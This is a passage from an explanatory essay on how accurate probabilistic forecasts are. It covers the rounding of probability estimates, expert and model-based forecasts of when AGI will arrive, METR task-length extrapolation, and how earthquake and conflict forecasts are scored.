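Kent had dropped his 11-phrase scale on a hunch about what the evidence could support. Mark Lowenthal, a veteran of US intelligence and the author of a standard textbook, had a similar hunch when he asked how a 6-in-10 chance differed from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested these hunches with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider band and calculated how much this worsened its Brier score. With three equal bands, for example, an 88% forecast becomes 83.3%. If the extra precision had carried no information, the rounding would not have worsened the scores. If forecasters had been overconfident, it might even have improved them.

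The table gives the median increase in error across the questions.

| Forecasters | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding to three bands is like reporting low, medium or high confidence, and rounding to two is like writing "we judge that" before whatever seems more likely than not. Both lose a lot of information. The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the 2% to 25% makes the score about 150 times worse.

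Rounding to seven bands has smaller effects than the paper's general argument suggests. For most forecasters, ODNI's scale loses about 1% in accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from a reasonably fine scale whose bands everybody understood the same way, and very little came from further digits. Lowenthal was therefore roughly right about ordinary forecasters. Seven equal bands put 60% and 70% together, and rounding forecasts in that band raised the error by about 2% for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters, the median increase was about 4%.

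Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands to which forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing their accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, the same number of phrases that Kent discarded as too many. Those bands are about nine percentage points wide, so the study doesn't show that forecasters can distinguish 62% from 63%. After controlling for accuracy, training and teamwork predicted how many bands people could use, but education and numeracy hardly did, so an agency needn't exempt its less numerate analysts from giving numbers.

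The method favours words by assuming that every reader turns a phrase back into the midpoint of the right band. Kent's colleagues couldn't do that with a phrase they had approved themselves, so undefined phrases probably lose much more accuracy than the table shows. On the other hand, the tournament questions had clear answers, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The results held up for the longer-range forecasts in the data, but none of those were for several years ahead.

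### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Political forecasts are generally less accurate for more distant dates. Tetlock's 2005 study found that accuracy declined over one to five years, at rates that varied by region and subject. It had no results for longer periods, although critics of forecasting have often cited it as if it did.

Tetlock also asked a few longer-range questions, and the last answers became available in 2022. In 1988 and again in 1997, he asked how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which might make them easier to predict 25 years ahead than, for example, who will be US president.

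Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists beat well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing earns 0.5. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders, no score fell below 0.75, and the highest was 0.86, for forecasts only five years ahead.

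These scores are remarkable for such distant events. The researchers attribute them to a mixture of able forecasters and fairly easy questions, and admit that Pakistan was obviously more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had to hurry. The scores also depend on a handful of events. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

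This study has a more basic limit as a defense of AI timelines, because a ranking score doesn't depend on the size of the probabilities, only their order. A forecaster who gave Pakistan 90% and Ireland 9% would score the same as one who gave them 10% and 1%. The study shows that people can sometimes tell decades ahead which places are at high risk, as seismologists can with hazard maps. It gives little evidence that they can tell how high the risk is or when the event will come. Those are the only questions left for AGI, because its arrival would be a single worldwide event with no places to rank.

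Long-range forecasters also tend to underestimate how quickly risk builds up over the years, and a reader can check for this mistake without waiting for the outcome. A constant 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, becomes 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years, 60% within ten and 60% within 25. At a constant rate, 50% over five years would become 75% over ten and 97% over 25. The forecast implies that the chance of the event, if it hasn't happened yet, falls from 50% in the first five years to 20% in the next five, and to zero from year ten onwards. The forecaster may have a reason for that, such as the ones Ord gives for expecting slower AI progress in the 2030s, but otherwise at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

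Tetlock and his co-authors have since applied tournament methods to even harder subjects. Their 2025 papers include one on forecasts of existential risk and another on whether people who disagree about AI risk change their minds when they debate it.

### Do numbers mislead the people who use them?

One objection to numerical probabilities is that they convey false authority, however accurate they are. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it used phrases rather than numbers because numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". A president who hears "70%" may assume that it was calculated when it is only an analyst's judgement.

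Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour and so make officials readier to gamble. Officials who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received phrases, and more willing to gather further information first. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate.

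Similarly, in the rounding study, rounding the most extreme forecasts (those below about 14% or above 86%) slightly improved the median Brier score among people who weren't superforecasters. On a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it improved the median by 7.5%. Superforecasters lost accuracy when their extreme forecasts were rounded, more than when forecasts elsewhere on the scale were. This matters for any precaution with a low action threshold, because the decision then depends on whether a small probability is really 1% or 5%. A small probability from someone with a proven record can be very informative, but one from an untrained expert deserves more suspicion than a 40% forecast from the same expert would.

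The worry that numbers give forecasts false authority has some basis, but using phrases instead is a poor solution. In 1951, people who used the same phrase didn't realize that the probabilities they meant by it ranged from 20% to 80%, and no reader could have corrected for this. An official who is given a number can at least ask where it came from, compare it with other people's numbers and check it later. Training also seems to reduce the harm, and in the tournament an hour of it produced a lasting improvement in accuracy.

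US agencies have been slow to act on this. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976, as an article from the CIA recounts, but verbal phrases remained the norm. After a talk in 2015, someone asked Tetlock whether the agencies would learn from the tournaments. According to Long Now, the foundation that hosted him, he gave a 70% chance that within ten years national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. Ten years have passed, but most of those estimates are secret, so outsiders can't check his forecast.

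## What forecasts of AI timelines say and why they differ

In September 2026 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, published a median date of 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task. Two months later the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027. The dates differ partly because they are for different events, partly because the questions were worded differently, and partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving.

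### The latest forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. For its latest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Respondents answered in December 2024, so the results were more than 18 months old when they appeared. The results probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to.

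The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That median assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely, so the implied chance that it arrives by 2050 is about 40%.

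Besides the weak AGI question described earlier, Metaculus has a harder one. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, it requires a system that can build a Lego set, pass interviews for programming jobs and answer questions in any field as well as an expert.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) contains the newest forecasts, which give dates for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers and no AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

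| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weak AGI | median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | AGI, harder question | median October 2032 |
| Ord | early 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
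| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if so |

The heads of AI companies rarely give a full distribution. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes two statements by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he said "almost certainly no later than 2030" of a similar milestone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,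 but a company can set a target that it thinks it will probably miss. Company heads see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

### How surveys and crowds produce a date

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people. They asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, machines had a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, which is the median forecast.

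The averaged curve is wide partly because individuals are unsure and partly because they disagree, and quoting only the median hides both. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve. It combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

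Metaculus also combines many people's forecasts, but it gives more weight to those who have been right before. That should help if people who are good at forecasting elections and product launches are also good at forecasting AGI, but nobody has been able to check whether they are.

The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say in future, because no outside judge can settle whether AI progress has been "rapid". The average expert answered that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as a plain probability and corrected it after criticism. The expected share of panelists who choose "rapid" can differ from the probability that most of them do. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the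 others would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, but all of them would think a majority for "rapid" impossible.

### Models based on computing power

Some forecasters build a model instead of asking people for a date. In a compute-based model, they estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that reaches some milestone, and how quickly companies will get there by buying chips and finding more efficient methods. Both estimates are uncertain, so the forecasters give each a range, draw values from the ranges thousands of times, and calculate an arrival date each time to produce a probability distribution over dates.

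The hard part is estimating how much computing power the milestone needs. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's measurements of task length for this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead switched to preferring coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and project it forward. For example, if engineers now work three times as fast and the uplift minus one doubles every six months, it would grow from 2 to 16 in 18 months, and engineers would then work 17 times as fast. If that were enough to make human programmers unnecessary, the forecast would be 18 months.

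This method also has a weakness, because companies mostly measure uplift by asking their staff. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true if other things, such as waiting for experiments to finish, now limit progress. The employees could also be overestimating their productivity gain.

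### Extrapolating task length

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's data from January 2026 show the time horizon doubling every 196 days on the trend since 2019, every 131 days on the trend since 2023 and every 89 days on the trend since 2024. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

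To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target. If *H* is the starting horizon, *G* the target and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(G/H)

Going from 12 hours in early February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 967 days, until September 2028. The table repeats this calculation from the same starting point for other targets and doubling times.

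| Target | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | April 2028 | April 2029 | November 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | March 2029 | August 2030 | November 2032 |

For a target of one year, using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays the date by 26 months. Tripling the target delays it by only five to ten months, because it adds just 1.6 doublings. So the doubling time matters more unless the forecaster is very unsure what the target should be. At the middle doubling time, a target of a whole career gives a date 38 months later than a target of one month.

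Kokotajlo changed both assumptions in April 2026, cutting his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his target from three years to one, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In this simple calculation, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 11 to 13 months and the lower target by 6 to 9. His model has other parts and sets its target for tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, but his median forecast for the full automation of coding moved by a similar total, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

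The starting point matters less, since halving it adds only one doubling to the forecast, but it is getting harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Other extrapolations avoid choosing a target task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real jobs. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. This forecast covers separate tasks and gives no date for AGI. A project that needs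 20 such tasks in a row, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed only 36% of the time if nobody corrected the mistakes.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 models

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* also extrapolated task length. In 2025 a critic who writes online as titotal attacked them at length, particularly for assuming that each doubling of that length could take less time than the last.

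A small change to the calculation above shows why this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. However many doublings there are, they then take no more than 1,310 days in total. AI would reach a one-year horizon in January 2028, a 40-year horizon in September 2028, and an infinite horizon in September 2029. The measured starting horizon also has much less effect on the forecast. If it had been one minute in February 2026 instead of 12 hours, AI would reach a one-year horizon only about a year later, compared with more than three years later if the doubling time were constant.

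Two arguments support the assumption. Somebody who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the earlier ones. AI may also speed up the research that produces the later doublings. But the modeller chooses 10%, rather than 2% or nothing, by judgement, and that choice can shift the forecast by years.

AI Futures Project replied most fully with a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, as a reader pointed out under titotal's critique. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were listing disagreement over this setting among the method's "huge weaknesses",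 because it can lead to vastly different predictions. They also conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

titotal seems to have been right about the mathematics, and the authors have more or less accepted the point. But this doesn't mean the original dates were too early. By November 2026 the team believed that AI was speeding up research more than it did at that point in the original scenario, and that the more careful model had predicted progress that was too slow.

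### Where the spread comes from

Differences in definition explain some of the spread in the forecasts. The same Metaculus community expects the two versions of AGI to arrive about four years apart. The gap is larger between forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of what people use it for, and a labour ministry would care more about the second kind. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then a 50% chance that ten years or more will pass before AI does half of them.

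A looser definition can also lead researchers to say that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such AI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Besides using a looser definition, the survey had a small sample and took place nearly two years after AI Impacts' latest survey.

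Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"). They asked others the same about every *occupation* ("full automation of labor"). The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

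Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But people in both groups of the survey were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption by companies can't explain why the second date is later unless they ignored the instruction. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention one difference that could matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date.

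Even the format of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. People with a settled view would have given much the same answer in either format, so many respondents were probably forming a view as they answered. A survey median of 2042 or 2047 is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it shows that the researchers don't think the idea is absurd.

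Forecasts also differ because their models are structured differently. The November update from Lifland and colleagues uses several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. A method based on self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and one based on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The team's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's latest estimate, gives February 2027. These dates lie within about a year and a half of each other, but their closeness is limited evidence of accuracy because most of the methods rely on data from one company over one year. An error in that data could move all the dates together.

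The remaining differences reflect real disagreement about AI. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues write that even people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

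Much of this disagreement is about whether test results carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they mostly don't, because tests need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a forecaster who extrapolates the chart is measuring progress towards the wrong target, and a better estimate of the doubling time wouldn't fix that. However, Naam used little data from Anthropic, which is where the strongest evidence for faster progress comes from.

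### How the forecasts have moved

AI Impacts has asked its two main questions four times.

| Year of survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 66 years earlier over the next two surveys. Alexander found that forecasts for narrower milestones also slipped between 2016 and 2022, typically by three years. They would have slipped by six if they had followed Platt's law, the old joke that transformative AI is always 30 years off. Since 2022, forecast dates have moved earlier. Ord notes that the average wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

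Individual forecasters have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, and in April it began to move earlier again. Over roughly the same period, Ege Erdil, who expects a much longer wait, moved his forecast earlier, to a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

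METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland said his median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

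The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR said that much of it could be read in more than one way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calling for far more and better evidence. The article adds that most people who worry about AI takeover still think the worst risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

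A forecaster with a wide distribution should expect to move a long way when good evidence arrives, so a large revision doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was bad. But the earlier forecast limits how often large revisions should happen. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% to 27% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive before 2028. If his estimate was 15%, his future estimates should average 15%, so he should have expected the figure to climb to 50% no more than 30% of the time (30% of 50% is already 15%). In November the team's estimates for this milestone were between 35% and 65%. His earlier distribution allowed for a move this large, although comparing the medians makes it look like a reversal.

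The forecast of the speed-up itself did worse. In August even the team's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Such an unlikely result doesn't prove the model wrong, but it should lower a forecaster's confidence in it. If the team had been 80% confident in the model, and the alternative was a looser one that gave the same result a 20% chance, their confidence in the original should fall to 44%. The team is looking for what went wrong and has reached no firm conclusion. The measurement could also be off, because METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were as low as 1.3.

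## How to judge a forecast that names no date

A single outcome can almost never show that a probabilistic forecast was wrong, so researchers judge forecasters on many forecasts together. That is easy for rain and possible for small earthquakes and wars, but AGI will arrive at most once.

### Calibration and scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 30% chance and 60 of them happen, she is well calibrated at 30%.

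A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of monthly counts of deaths from armed conflict in each country are zero. Someone who gave every country a 13% chance of deaths every month would be almost perfectly calibrated. But she would give Ukraine and Iceland the same 13%, so her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide where to send aid.

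Suppose a second forecaster gives 85% to a tenth of the countries and 5% to the rest, and the deaths occur at those rates. Her forecasts also average 13% and are calibrated, but they are far more useful, and a score can measure the difference.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. It averages 0.113 for the first forecaster and 0.056 for the second.

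The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave 85% to an event that happened, she scores ln 0.85, or −0.16. If she gave it 5%, she scores −3.0. Scores closer to zero are better. Here the first forecaster averages −0.386 and the second −0.221.

A forecast's information gain is its log score minus the log score of a baseline forecast. With the constant 13% as the baseline, the second forecaster gains 0.165 per forecast. Since e^0.165 is 1.18, she typically gave 1.18 times as much probability to what happened as the baseline did.

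The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many simpler rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and a forecaster believed an event had a 60% chance. Her expected penalty would be 0.48 if she said 60% but only 0.40 if she said 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty would be 0.24 if she said 60% and 0.40 if she said 100%.

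The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is only slightly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Someone who gave it 0% gets a log score of negative infinity, which no later success can offset.

A forecast of a date or a number needs a score for the whole distribution. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a date, it takes every possible deadline, calculates the Brier score for "the event will have happened by then", and adds up the results:

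CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date *x*, *y* is the date when it does happen, and the bracket equals 1 from that date on and 0 before it. Suppose one forecaster is certain that an event will come in 2035 and another gives even odds to 2030 and 2040. If it comes in 2040, the first scores 5, because a point prediction's score is the number of years it misses by. The second gave a 50% probability that the event would have happened by any date between 2030 and 2040, so she scores 0.5² × 10, or 2.5, which is better. If the event comes in 2041, the scores rise only to 6 and 3.5. Under the log score, both forecasters would get an infinite penalty, since neither gave 2041 any probability.

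### Earthquake models that run without their authors

Good scores mean little if researchers can adjust a model after seeing the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues describe a 13,000-parameter neural network, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would occur. Two other researchers then matched its results with a two-parameter model. In a survey of 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes, only about two-thirds compared the new model with a baseline, and most of the baselines were weak.

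Seismologists guard against this through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that fixes the region, the magnitudes, the data and the tests in advance. CSEP grew out of a working group that began collecting rival models in 2001 instead of trying to agree on one, according to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

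*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how forecasts were tested in California. Research groups gave their code to a testing centre, which ran it every day without them. At midnight, each model used the earthquakes so far to calculate the expected number in the next 24 hours for each small square of the map and each narrow band of magnitude. The groups could not update their models' parameters, so every forecast was a true test.

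*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 27 models, which produced 51,625 daily forecasts between 2007 and 2018. The main analysis covers the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of about magnitude 4 and above. There were 597 such earthquakes.

CSEP's number test checks whether the total count was plausible under the model. The simplest version assumes that earthquakes occur independently, so the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. One version of ETAS, the clustering model that many agencies use, forecast about 678 earthquakes over 11 years, so the count should have been between about 627 and 729. It was 579, and the model failed. A version of STEP, another clustering model, predicted 254 over a shorter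 period and passed because 246 occurred. Only two of the 21 models passed this test.

But earthquakes cluster, so their numbers vary much more than the Poisson distribution allows. Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a wider distribution based on California's past earthquakes, and 20 of the 21 models passed, which they call a milestone. This is a good result for code that ran unchanged for years, but the wider distribution also makes the test easier to pass. One model passed despite overestimating the number of earthquakes by about 44%.

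The likelihood tests cover the locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes. The testers calculate how probable the real pattern was under the model, then do the same for 10,000 artificial patterns that the model generates. If at least 95% of the artificial patterns are more probable than the real one, the model fails. Over the whole period, 15 of the 21 models were consistent with the earthquakes' locations and 20 with their magnitudes.

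A vague model can pass these tests, just as a vague forecaster can be calibrated. To find out which models are useful, Bayona and colleagues measured their information gain over a fixed map of long-term earthquake rates. From January 2009 to September 2010, which included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and its aftershocks, ETAS and STEP each gained about 5.85 per map square in which an earthquake occurred, meaning that they typically gave about 350 times as much probability as the map did to earthquakes like those that happened. During a period in 2012 that included a swarm, their advantage was too small to be statistically significant. Another model had a gain of −3.96 in that period, meaning that it typically gave about a fiftieth as much probability as the map did to what happened.

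Most of the models' advantage came after large earthquakes had begun. On the days when four of the largest sequences or swarms started, every model predicted too few earthquakes. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), a report for the Statewide California Earthquake Center, points out that most of CSEP's scores also count all earthquakes equally, although the few largest matter most. A model can therefore have an excellent record while providing little information about the earthquakes people fear most.

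A forecast is also hard to score when the outcome falls outside the range of a model's simulations. Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, simulated each month 100,000 times and counted how often each number of earthquakes occurred. In some places the real number was higher than in any simulation, so the raw probability was zero and the log score infinitely bad. They could extend the curve beyond the simulations, assign a small minimum probability or leave the case out, and the choice affected which model scored better. AI timeline models also get their probabilities from simulated histories, so anyone who scores them will need a rule for such cases, preferably set before one occurs.

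### Forecasting deaths in war

Researchers in international relations have recently begun to score whole distributions too. In the VIEWS challenge, which Hegre and colleagues organised, 13 teams forecast how many people would die in armed conflicts involving a state, for each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to submit their final forecasts before that period began. Some teams also made forecasts for small squares of the map in Africa and the Middle East.

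The organisers asked for distributions because a single number hides the risk that matters most to people who want early warning. A country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none has an expected 1.2 deaths. So does a country with an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, but only the first might be on the edge of a war. In an earlier competition with single-number forecasts, most of the models scored worse than one that always predicted no change, a forecast that is usually right but never gives early warning.

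Each team submitted up to 1,000 values drawn from its distribution for each country and month. The organisers score these with the CRPS, the negative log score and the mean interval score, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

The interval score adds the width of the forecast interval to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the interval missed. An interval from 2027 to 2050 for an AI event would score 23 if the event came within it. An interval from 2027 to 2030 would score 3 if it was right, but 33 if the event came in 2033. Forecasters therefore have a reason to give a narrow interval only when they have the evidence for it.

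One year of wars is not much data, even with more than 2,000 pairs of country and month, because a few large wars dominate the total. Hegre and colleagues therefore also collected forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, made using only earlier data. Seismologists call this a pseudo-prospective test. It is weaker than a truly prospective test because the researchers already know what happened and may unintentionally choose a model that fits it.

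### What waiting teaches

People who disagree about AI timelines sometimes suggest waiting to see who is right, but that can take decades. Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, and forecaster B gives it 2%. A then gives five years without AGI a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and B gives it 0.98⁵, or 90%. If those years pass without AGI, they favour B by only about 1.5 to 1, so someone who had trusted the two equally should then put about 60% on B. It would take 35 years without AGI to favour B by 20 to 1.

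The arrival of AGI is much stronger evidence than a year without it. If AGI arrives in the first year, that favours A by 5 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from almost 19 years without it. But by then it is too late to use the answer to prepare.

Even a very aggressive forecast is hard to refute this way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If no such AI arrives by then, someone who gave it only a 5% chance will have assigned the actual outcome 1.5 to 2.7 times as much probability as the project did. That would be evidence against the project's forecast, but too weak to refute it.

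### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

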